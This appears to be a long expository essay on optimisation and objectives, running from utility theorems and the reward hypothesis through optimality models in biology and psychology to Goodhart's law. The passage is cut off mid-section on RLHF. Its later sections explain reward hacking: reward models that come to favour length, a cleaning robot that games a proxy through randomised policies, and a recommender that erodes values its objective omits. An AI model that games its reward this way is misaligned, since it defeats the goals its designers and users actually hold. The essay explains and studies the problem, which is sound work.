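If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, a utility function represents them, but this doesn't show that she should choose by maximising it. The banana's utility is 0.7 because of what she prefers, so the fact that 0.7 is greater than 0.5 isn't her reason for preferring the banana to the coin toss. Calculating can still help her. The theorem doesn't determine her preferences in simple comparisons, but once she has made a few, she can work out what she must prefer among complicated gambles to satisfy the axioms.

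*Decision Theory*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, treats expected utility as a way to assess the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself. On this view, rational people act as if they were maximising expected utility, even if they have never heard of it. Similarly, a scientist who fits an objective to observed behaviour assumes only that the subject acts as if maximising it.

Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's can't justify the rule that people should maximise expected utility, though many philosophers have taken them to do so. One reason is that the same preferences fit more than one description. Ranking gambles by the cube of their expected utility leads to exactly the same choices as ranking them by expected utility, so the choices can't show which rule people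 should follow. Anyone who recommends maximising also has to say why people should obey the axioms, because the theorems take them as given.

Dantzig's diet shows how little the existence of a utility function can help in practice. If his preferences among menus satisfied all four axioms, as they may well have, then some function ranked menus as he did. But he could have found that function only by comparing menus, and the computer needed a formula first, so he had to give it a proxy.

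### The reward hypothesis

The same question arises in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's action in every state.

The reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton put it forward in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. Bowling and colleagues explain that if the hypothesis is true, and if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy proposed, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

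A utility function can score a whole history at once, but a reward function has to score each step separately, and the scores are then added up. Researchers normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward.

The paper's main example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. The reverse case, in which it must take the same action in both states, is easier to picture. Suppose a robot visits a left room and then a right room, each with a red button and a green one, and moves on whichever button it presses. Its designer accepts red in both rooms or green in both, and wants rewards that rank these two policies equally and above the two that mix colours.

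Let L(red) be the reward for pressing red in the left room, and so on. The last column uses the example values L(red) = 3, L(green) = 1, R(red) = 2 and R(green) = 4.

| Left room | Right room | Total reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | L(red) + R(red) | 5 |
| green | green | L(green) + R(green) | 5 |
| red | green | L(red) + R(green) | 7 |
| green | red | L(green) + R(red) | 3 |

The totals of the two matching policies add up to the sum of all four rewards, and so do the totals of the two mixed policies, so the two sums are equal whatever the rewards are. If both matching policies earn v, the mixed policies together earn 2v, and at least one of them must earn v or more. In the example, the matching policies each earn 5, but the robot can earn 7 by pressing red and then green.

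Letting the matching policies earn different amounts doesn't help. If each of them beat both mixed policies, the two matching policies would together earn more than the two mixed ones, which is impossible. Repeated visits don't help either, because the robot visits each room equally often under all four policies.

The designer could give up on the tie and reward red with 1 point in each room. The robot would then behave acceptably as long as both red buttons worked. But if the left one jammed, the robot would press green on the left and red on the right, which earns 1 point, instead of pressing green twice, which earns none. This is one of the policies she wanted to exclude, and the robot would choose it because the reward did not make two greens as good as two reds.

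Abel and colleagues give a more natural case, a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No Markov reward can express this goal because, as *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains, if two policies are both optimal, any policy that mixes their actions is optimal too. A Markov reward also can't make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would then be optimal too.

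To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. For each set, they ran a linear program that either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. This shows that the failures are not confined to contrived examples. But the sets were random and did not come from real tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how often a designer would run into the problem in practice.

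They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who isn't sure where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward, even if she could write one for each environment separately.

### Adding memory

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. If those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, some reward always expresses the goal. At each step, the designer can pay the agent the change in utility that the step brings about:

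reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But in general, computing them requires a complete record of the past, so they aren't Markov.

For a Markov reward, the preferences have to satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Take any two histories and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires the difference in their utility to be multiplied by a number γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t. A Markov reward r exists if and only if all five axioms hold, and utility then has the form:

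u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

An early step can make the agent care less about what comes afterwards, but it can't reverse the agent's preferences. The button task requires a reversal, because the better button on the right is whichever colour the agent pressed on the left.

The natural fix is to count the robot's memory as part of the state. If the robot records which button it pressed in the left room, the right room becomes two states, "right room after red" and "right room after green". The designer can then give 1 point for pressing the matching button in either state, so both acceptable policies earn 1 and the mixed ones earn 0.

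Memory also helps with some attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent is given 0 or 1 with equal probability, then adds either 0 or 1. Always adding 1 gives an average total of 1.5, with a variance of 0.25. Adding 1 to a 0 and 0 to a 1 always gives a total of 1. A designer who subtracts more than twice the variance from the average prefers the steady total, but the agent must remember the first number to achieve it.

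Storing a record of the past in the state increases the number of states. A record of one button press needs two versions of a state, but a record of the last 20 presses needs more than a million. Abel and colleagues doubt that agents can reasonably learn from rewards that depend on whole histories, because the number of possible histories grows so fast. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute such rewards. A designer can keep the record short by storing only the parts of the past that matter, but she has to know in advance which parts those are.

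No amount of memory helps when a goal breaks the original four axioms, as limits on averages can. Suppose the operator of a driverless taxi wants to earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of charge a day on average. Plan A earns €50 a day and uses 10 units. Plan B earns €90 but uses 12, so A is better. Now suppose the operator tosses a coin each morning and leaves the taxi parked all day if it lands tails. Plan A then averages €25 and 5 units, and plan B averages €45 and 6 units. Both are now within the limit, so B is better.

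Mixing both plans with the same alternative reverses the preference. This breaks independence, so no utility function represents the operator's goal. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such tasks fall outside the reward hypothesis. This restricts what one number can express, but it is a mild problem for optimisation in general, because the operator can write their limit as a constraint, as Stigler did with his nutrients.

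### Options that no number can rank

Completeness requires a person to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Philosophers have used cases like his to argue that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the reasoning, which the philosopher Ruth Chang called the small-improvement argument. Applied to the two careers, it runs:

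1. Neither the legal career nor the musical career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the same career without it.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical career.
4. Therefore the original two careers are not equally good, since otherwise the higher salary would have made law the better choice.

An objective can't reproduce this pattern. If neither career scores higher, both must have the same score, say 70. A rise in salary might then lift law to 70.1, which puts it above music and contradicts the third step.

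Some philosophers reply that the careers have a ranking but the person doesn't know it. If she knew everything about how each life would go, she might see that one was better. An objective would then exist, but nobody would know enough to write it down.

John Broome and others argue instead that the ranking is vague. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs more carefully doesn't settle the matter. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that law is better than music. If the two were incommensurable, it would be false. Broome also argues that because vagueness certainly exists, incommensurability does not. But his argument depends on a principle, and other philosophers have found many counterexamples to it. If the vagueness account is right, many objectives fit the person's values equally well, some putting law ahead and others music, and choosing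 one adds precision that her values lack.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that the options are beyond comparison. She believes that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, may be on a par in creativity. Chang considers a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. She argues that such a small difference between neighbours can't turn comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Parity may make it reasonable to choose either career, but a single number to maximise can't represent it, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

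The dispute matters less to someone writing a program that scores careers. The program has to score law higher than music, lower or the same, and on each of these accounts the person's own judgements don't determine which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers reject one possible defence of utility theory, that a rational person ought to make up her mind. In their view, rationality governs the judgements people hold but doesn't oblige them to hold any. Most decision theorists ask only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other requirements. Raz's chooser passes this test, since she could consistently rank music above both versions of the legal career, below both, or between them. Each ranking would yield a usable objective, but nothing in her preferences favours one over the others.

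### Choosing when no option is best

People often have to act before they have finished comparing their options. Sen calls this decisional inescapability, and it is one of his reasons for separating two ideas that are easy to confuse:

- An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option.
- An option is *maximal* if no other option is better.

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks in the old philosophical tale, shows the difference. If the ass finds the haystacks equally good, both are optimal and it can eat either one. If it can't rank them, neither is optimal, and it will starve if it waits for an optimal option. Both haystacks are still maximal, and starving isn't because either haystack is better, so the ass will eat if it accepts any maximal option.

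An option with the highest score on an objective is always optimal in Sen's sense, because scores rank every pair of options. Without a complete ranking there may be no optimal option, but a finite list always has at least one maximal option if the preferences contain no cycles. Methods for handling several objectives often start from the list of maximal options, which may be very long, and need some further way to choose among them.

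Accepting any maximal option also carries a risk when choices come one after another. Suppose the well-paid lawyer is offered a career as a clarinettist. Music is no worse, so she accepts. Later she is offered the legal career at the original, lower salary. That is no worse than music, so she accepts again and is back in law on lower pay, even though neither swap was for something worse than what she had. She can protect herself by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up, but then she has to remember her earlier choices, like the robot with the buttons.

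## Optimality as an explanation in physics, biology and psychology

Scientists also use optimisation to describe behaviour rather than recommend it. A biologist, for example, may model a fly as if it were maximising the number of eggs it fertilises. Any behaviour maximises some function, so such a description is informative only if scientists have grounds for the objective apart from the behaviour itself. Physicists can justify the objective with an exact equation and biologists can appeal to natural selection, but psychologists often have much weaker grounds.

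### Least action

Ferris and Wright claim in *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization* that "nature optimizes". They point out that balls come to rest in valleys, and that planets and rays of light follow the principle of least action.

For a particle of mass m on a line, the action of a path is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy V, added up over the journey:

S = ∫ (½mẋ² − V(x)) dt

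Here x is the particle's position and ẋ its velocity. The principle compares all paths between the same two points that take the same time. It requires the action of the actual path to be stationary, which means that a small change to the path alters the action only in proportion to the square of the change. Despite the principle's name, the action need not be the least. Height, for example, is stationary at the lowest point of a valley, but also at the top of a pass, where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others.

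A bead sliding without friction on a globe can obey the laws of motion without taking the path of least action. With no other forces, it moves along a great circle at constant speed. Between two points on the equator, it could take a short arc of 90° or a long arc of 270°. Both journeys obey the laws of motion, but to arrive in the same time by the long arc, the bead has to go three times as fast, which makes the action nine times as great. The long arc isn't even the shortest of the paths close to it, because bowing the whole arc slightly towards the north pole shortens it, though bending one half slightly north and the other half slightly south lengthens it.

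The principle is equivalent to Newton's law. Shift a path by a small amount η(t) that is zero at both ends, and the action changes, to first order, by:

−∫ (mẍ + V′(x)) η dt

This is zero for every possible η only if mẍ = −V′(x), that is, only if mass times acceleration equals force. The equation determines the particle's acceleration from its current position, without reference to a destination or purpose. The action principle seems purposeful because the physicist specifies the particle's endpoint in advance.

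The principle is still useful because physicists can write down a single quantity for a complicated system and derive its equations of motion in whatever coordinates are convenient. But for the particle, it makes the same predictions as Newton's law. Explaining the motion of Ferris and Wright's ball doesn't require a purpose either, since friction drains its energy until it stops, possibly in a hollow far above the valley floor.

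### How biologists build an optimality model

Natural selection gives biologists a reason to expect something like maximisation, because animals that are better at surviving and reproducing leave more descendants. To turn this into a prediction, a biologist has to specify four things, which *Efficiency Is the Enemy*, a teaching text critical of optimisation, lists as the actor, the objective, the set of strategies and the constraints. Biologists usually call the quantity to maximise the currency. For a bird feeding on berries, the strategies might be how long to stay at each bush, the currency might be energy gained per minute, and the flying time between bushes would be a constraint.

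An animal's energy intake is a proxy for its number of offspring, and the proxy fails if the bush with the most food is also where hawks hunt. In *Optimality models in behavioural biology*, McNamara, Houston and Collins recommend using reproductive value, roughly the future reproduction an animal can expect from its present state, as a common measure for weighing food against danger. Reproductive value is closer than energy to what selection acts on, but it is harder to measure.

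Most of these models also leave out genetics. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, explain that modellers expect selection to overcome any genetic or developmental obstacle to an important trait. A model's prediction therefore depends on that expectation as well as on the currency.

### Parker's dung flies

The biologist Geoffrey Parker applied this method to yellow dung flies. *Yellow dung flies* (Cannon, 2023) describes how males wait around fresh cow pats and seize females as they arrive, without courtship. A female has usually mated before. The longer a male mates with her, the more of her eggs he fertilises in place of earlier males, but the less time he has to find another female.

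According to Charnov and Parker (1995), in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, the last male to mate for t minutes fertilises a share 1 − e^(−ct) of the eggs, where c measures how fast he transfers sperm. If he also spends s minutes on finding and guarding each female, the currency is the share of a clutch fertilised per minute:

(1 − e^(−ct)) / (s + t)

Each extra minute of mating gains the male less than the one before. He should stop when the gain from another minute has fallen to his average gain per minute over the whole cycle of searching, mating and guarding. This rule is the marginal value theorem, which also gives the best time for the bird to leave a bush. The table applies the rule with illustrative values of c = 0.06 and s = 150.

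| Mating time (minutes) | Share of eggs fertilised | Clutches per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 4.11 |
| 30 | 83% | 4.64 |
| 42 | 92% | 4.79 |
| 50 | 95% | 4.75 |
| 80 | 99% | 4.31 |

The optimum is about 42 minutes. In 1993, Parker and two colleagues used field data to predict 41.5 minutes for males that treat all females alike. Cannon reports that the observed time is highly variable, typically 20 to 50 minutes.

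The prediction lies inside that range, but this is a weak test. In the example, any mating time from 30 to 50 minutes gives at least 96% of the best possible rate, so a male that misses the optimum by ten minutes loses little. Mating times of five minutes or three hours would have counted against the model.

Parker and his colleagues also made a more specific prediction. Fertilisation rises much faster with a virgin female, so a male that could recognise one should mate with her for about 11 minutes and with other females for about 42. But mating times did not differ. The researchers suggested that males can't tell the females apart, or that mating times with virgins don't serve the male's interests. Only 3% of the females arriving at the dung were virgins, so males that couldn't recognise them would lose little by treating every female as already mated.

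### The dispute over adaptationism

In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked this way of handling failures. They complained that when one adaptive explanation fails, biologists look for another instead of considering that the trait may be an accident or a by-product of how the body develops. Their complaint may apply to the explanation that male flies can't recognise virgins, because it still treats the males as optimal, given an assumed limit on what they know. Maynard Smith, a leading user of optimality models, had conceded in a 1978 review that the difficulty of testing them was the most damaging of Lewontin's criticisms.

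Parker and Maynard Smith replied in 1990 that biologists assume optimality to test their ideas about the currency and the constraints, not to show that selection produces optimal solutions. On this view, the uniform mating times were a useful result. They showed that it could not be true both that males recognise virgins and that mating times serve the males, and an experiment on recognition could show which assumption was wrong.

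This is a good defence of the method, but it means that successful predictions can't count as evidence for optimality, because failed ones don't count against it. The defence also depends on somebody doing the further experiment. Until then, the revised model is the kind of replacement story that Gould and Lewontin described.

Rival currencies can at least lead to different predictions. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* presents a model in which males with limited sperm reserves optimise over each day. It predicts that larger males mate for longer. Defenders of this model would have to explain why Charnov and Parker report that larger males transfer sperm faster and mate for less time, so that the last male fertilises about 89% of the eggs whatever his size.

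Orzack and Sober treat the wider claim that selection shapes most traits this closely as a separate hypothesis. Testing it requires results on many traits, including those for which optimality models fail.

### Errors as the best use of limited thought

Psychologists face a harder case, because people often break the rules of expected utility theory and probability. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, explain many such errors by counting the cost of thinking. They define the best mental strategy as the one that maximises:

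expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort used

The feasible set contains only strategies that the brain can carry out. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and learning have mostly solved the problem of finding the best one, so people need not solve it themselves. The researcher states the task, makes assumptions about the available mental operations and their costs, derives the best strategy, and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and repeats the analysis, or stops if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

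One error Lieder and Griffiths discuss is probability matching. Suppose that in each round one of two buttons pays out, the left one 70% of the time and the right one 30%. Always pressing left would win 70% of rounds, but people tend to press left only about 70% of the time, which wins 58%.

Now suppose a player decides by imagining a round, based on past experience, and pressing whichever button wins in it. She will match probabilities. Imagining three rounds and pressing the button that wins most of them would raise her wins to 61%. But if pressing a button takes ten seconds and imagining a round takes one, she wins 3.2 times a minute by imagining one round and only 2.8 times by imagining three. Probability matching, which looks like an error, is then the better use of her time.

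Whether matching is optimal depends on how the player is assumed to think. A player who remembered that left wins more often could press it every time without imagining anything, and would win 4.2 times a minute. To explain matching as optimal, a researcher needs independent evidence that people use mental simulation and can't use this easier rule.

Some behaviour still counts as an error under this approach. Lieder and Griffiths describe experiments in which people judged, for example, whether more dots were moving left or right. Participants gathered more evidence than they would have under the strategy that earns the most points per second, although psychologists had often concluded that people decide too quickly. Lieder and Griffiths also say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They offer the approach as a method for building models, much as Parker and Maynard Smith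 offered optimality in biology.

### Objectives chosen after the data

In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis (2012) examined models in which the mind combines new evidence with prior expectations in the statistically best way and then acts to maximise utility. They argued that researchers can adjust a model's expectations and utilities until almost any behaviour counts as optimal.

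One of Bowers and Davis's examples concerns football goalkeepers, who save more penalties if they wait to see where the ball is going, yet mostly jump early. A 2009 study explained that keepers feel worse about conceding a goal if they haven't jumped, and that jumping is optimal once their objective includes this feeling. Bowers and Davis found the explanation reasonable but objected that if keepers had waited, researchers would have called that optimal too, with saving penalties as the objective.

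Expectations can be just as flexible. Objects often seem to move more slowly at low contrast. A 2002 model explained this by assuming that the visual system expects slow movement and relies on that expectation when evidence is poor. The modellers admitted they had no direct evidence for the assumption. When others found that fast objects at low contrast can seem faster than they are, defenders of the model replied that a different expectation would fit that result too.

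Griffiths, Chater and colleagues replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (2012) that particular models can be refuted, whereas a general framework for building models can only prove fruitful or unfruitful. They said the same of evolution by natural selection and of rival theories of the mind. They argued that neural network models have just as many adjustable parts, but that a Bayesian modeller has to make the assumptions explicit. They also denied that their usual aim was to show that people are optimal. In a rejoinder the same year, Bowers and Davis said that researchers do in practice treat a model's success as evidence of optimality. Anyone who defends the framework by saying it can only prove fruitful or unfruitful can't draw that inference, for the same reason as in biology.

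Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, asked whether claims of optimality are worth making. They identified four adjustable parts in a model of perception: the assumed noise in the senses, the prior expectations, the costs of different mistakes and the rule for deciding. They then reviewed eight classes of perceptual judgement and found reports of suboptimal behaviour in virtually every kind of task. They wanted psychologists to stop judging whether behaviour is optimal and instead test detailed models of how people reach decisions. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, took this approach in four experiments and concluded that most of the information in the senses is lost before people choose among several alternatives. Locating that loss is more informative than showing that people fall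 short of an ideal.

Stocker (2019), in *Credo for optimality*, agreed that the label "optimal" is of little use for comparing models but thought Rahnev and Denison had overlooked how many good models came from assuming optimality. He would keep the assumption and add constraints that reflect the brain's limits. Simen and Balcı (2018) likewise defended the hypothesis that people maximise their rate of reward, arguing that it had proved useful. Both replies support using optimality as a source of models to test, but neither justifies still claiming that people are optimal after a simpler model has predicted their behaviour equally well.

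### Making the explanation testable

Research on how people combine their senses shows what a fair test looks like. Suppose that someone judges the height of a block by sight and by touch, and that x₁ and x₂ are the two estimates, with variances σ₁² and σ₂². If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the most precise combined estimate is:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If sight alone gives 50 mm with a variance of 1, and touch alone gives 56 mm with a variance of 2, the optimal combined estimate is 52 mm with a variance of ⅔. The experimenter measures each sense separately, so the prediction is fixed before anyone uses both together. Rahnev and Denison report that an experiment of this kind in 2002 matched the formula well. In a later experiment, people located objects by sight and sound and relied on sight more than its accuracy justified. Since people can fail the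 test, passing it is some evidence that they combine their senses optimally.

Prior expectations can also be measured in advance. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study of everyday predictions that took its priors from real data on the quantities involved, which left much less room for adjustment than the assumption about slow movement did.

A fixed objective doesn't help if researchers report only the tasks that suit it. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* identifies selective choice of tasks and models as a problem in this literature, so researchers should settle both in advance and publish the failures. Averages can also hide individual biases. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed 68 sessions in which 17 people judged which way a pattern was tilted, and found significant bias in 57, though the group average in such tasks is usually close to optimal because individual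 biases cancel out.

Researchers could similarly test the goalkeepers' objective by asking keepers how much worse they would feel about conceding a goal if they hadn't jumped than if they had, then using the answers to predict which of them will wait for the kick. If keepers jump partly to be seen trying, they should wait more often in training when nobody is watching.

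## What happens to a goal when a proxy for it is maximised

A psychologist who assumes the wrong objective for goalkeepers only predicts their behaviour poorly, but an official or engineer who searches for whatever scores best on the wrong objective changes the world to match it. The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, where he wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers try to use them for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

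Neither wording specifies how much damage to expect. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. For example, a school wastes some effort if it raises its test scores without teaching its pupils anything, but it may leave them worse educated than before if it abandons science to drill them for a mathematics test.

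### How a proxy stops working

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant identify four mechanisms, which often occur together. The simplest is selection on noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidate is probably good but not the best. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, because the highest-scoring options usually lead partly because of error.

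Optimisation can also push a system outside the range in which people saw the proxy and the goal move together. A gardener who finds that two spoonfuls of fertiliser help a plant more than one may kill it with twenty. Dantzig's diet went wrong in a similar way, since dry weight may be a fair guide to how filling an ordinary meal is, but not to how filling 200 bouillon cubes are.

Sometimes an optimiser raises the proxy without advancing the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so a program that learns to grade answers may come to reward length. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that optimising for such a grade produces longer answers that are no better.

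The remaining mechanism is that others game the proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, whose theorem appears below, mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the ratings. Manheim and Garrabrant tell a story, which they treat as possibly legendary, about British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them.

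The remedy depends on how the proxy fails. Statistics can correct for noise using only the scores and some knowledge of how noisy they are. But it can't show what happens at twenty spoonfuls if nobody has used more than two, so *Embedded Agency* describes failures of that kind as harder to anticipate. Predicting how people will game a measure also requires knowing what they want.

### The optimiser's curse

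Selection on noise causes trouble even when every estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, start with three options that are all truly worth 0. Suppose they are projects, and a company's analysts estimate the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. Any one estimate averages 0. But the company picks the project with the highest estimate, and the highest of three such numbers averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. It expects 0.85 and gets nothing. The more projects it considers, the larger its disappointment:

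| Number of projects, all truly worth 0 | Average estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that unbiased estimates always have this tendency. The winner's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best project, and its true value is no higher, so the analysts overstate the winner by at least as much as they overstate the best project. Since their estimate of the best project is right on average, their estimate of the winner is right or too high on average.

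The overestimate is largest when the projects have the same true value. If the three have true values of −1, 0 and 1, the company chooses the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler originally gave this overestimate as 0.22, but corrected it in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) after a reader alerted them to an error in their simulation.

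Their remedy is to mix each estimate with what the company knew beforehand. Suppose the true values of such projects are normally distributed around an average m with variance τ², and the analysts' errors have variance σ². The best guess at a project's value is then:

m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

If m = 0 and both variances are 1, the company should halve every estimate. When it picks the project with the highest estimate out of ten, that estimate averages 2.18 and the project's true value averages 1.09, so halving removes the bias exactly. In the original example, the true values don't vary, so τ² is 0 and the formula returns 0 for every project.

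Halving every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged, so the company makes the same choice but budgets more realistically. The correction can change the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose project A has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 1, and project B has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4. Their corrected values are 1 and 0.6, so the company should prefer A.

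Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities would come from. If the company assumes that τ² is 1 when it is 0.25, it will value the winner of ten projects at 0.86 when the project is worth only 0.34. This is less of a problem for an organisation with a long record of similar decisions. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a related correction in simulations and at Meta. They report that it reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. But correcting for noise does not make up for a score that leaves out something that matters.

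### When the objective omits part of the goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens to the things a proxy leaves out. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A machine maximises an objective that includes only some of those attributes. The paper proves that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

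The example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Because diversity and well-being are hard to measure, the objective counts only revenue and engagement. The table follows the system from an illustrative starting point, on the assumptions that revenue and engagement rise together and that none of the four can fall below zero.

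| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score on the objective | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system is useful at first, because giving up a little diversity raises revenue a lot. After the third row, each further gain in revenue is worth less than the diversity lost, and by the end the designers are worse off than when they started. The score rises in every row, so someone who watches only the score can't see where utility peaked.

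In this example the loss is limited because diversity can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, that maximising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level. The result requires that some omitted attribute can fall very far. It also requires that changing the world too much in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, which can happen when each attribute has diminishing returns. Without these conditions, the harm may be small. If a shopper's objective omits something she barely values, for example, she loses little when the amount of it falls to zero.

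### Proxies that nobody can hack

Reinforcement learning researchers call it reward hacking when a machine earns a high proxy reward but a low true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when this is impossible. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

They illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose its owner values each clean room at 1. If she rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though she would prefer two clean rooms. If she rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe. A higher score then means at least one more clean room out of those two, and the most she can lose in return is the kitchen.

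This safety depends on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. If it can also choose at random, it could clean only the attic, on half of all days, and earn an average score of ½. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, earns 0. The robot would choose the first policy over the second, although the owner would get an average of half a clean room a day instead of one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their result covers machines that can choose any stochastic policy, meaning any rule that assigns probabilities to actions. If neither the proxy nor the true reward is constant, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Small changes to the policy's probabilities can shift these frequencies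 in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two rewards increase in the same direction, some shift raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Considering only policies with high proxy scores doesn't remove the problem.

A machine that chooses from a finite list of policies is different, because it can't take arbitrarily small steps. Skalse and colleagues proved that in this case there is an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies don't all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each state. It also finds that errors in a machine's model of its environment lead to a similar impossibility result, with no guarantee for finite lists. Even where Skalse and colleagues' guarantee applies,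 it doesn't identify which proxy is safe.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the standard set by Skalse and colleagues is clearly too restrictive, since only a rescaled copy of the true reward meets it. A proxy counts as hackable even if the one harmful change is one that no training process would ever produce. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is conservative and call for research on proxies that are approximately safe, or safe under limited optimisation. They have shown that almost no proxy is safe against every possible way of improving the score, but not how often real training improves it in a harmful way.

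### Rare and enormous errors

Developers of language models try to limit reward hacking by keeping a model close to its normal behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward function, called a reward model, to people's judgements of a model's answers, then train the language model to score well on it. They subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, usually a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

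KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to output x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this penalty works depends on how common very large errors in the reward are. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the output's true value and X is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if the frequency of large values falls more slowly than any exponential.

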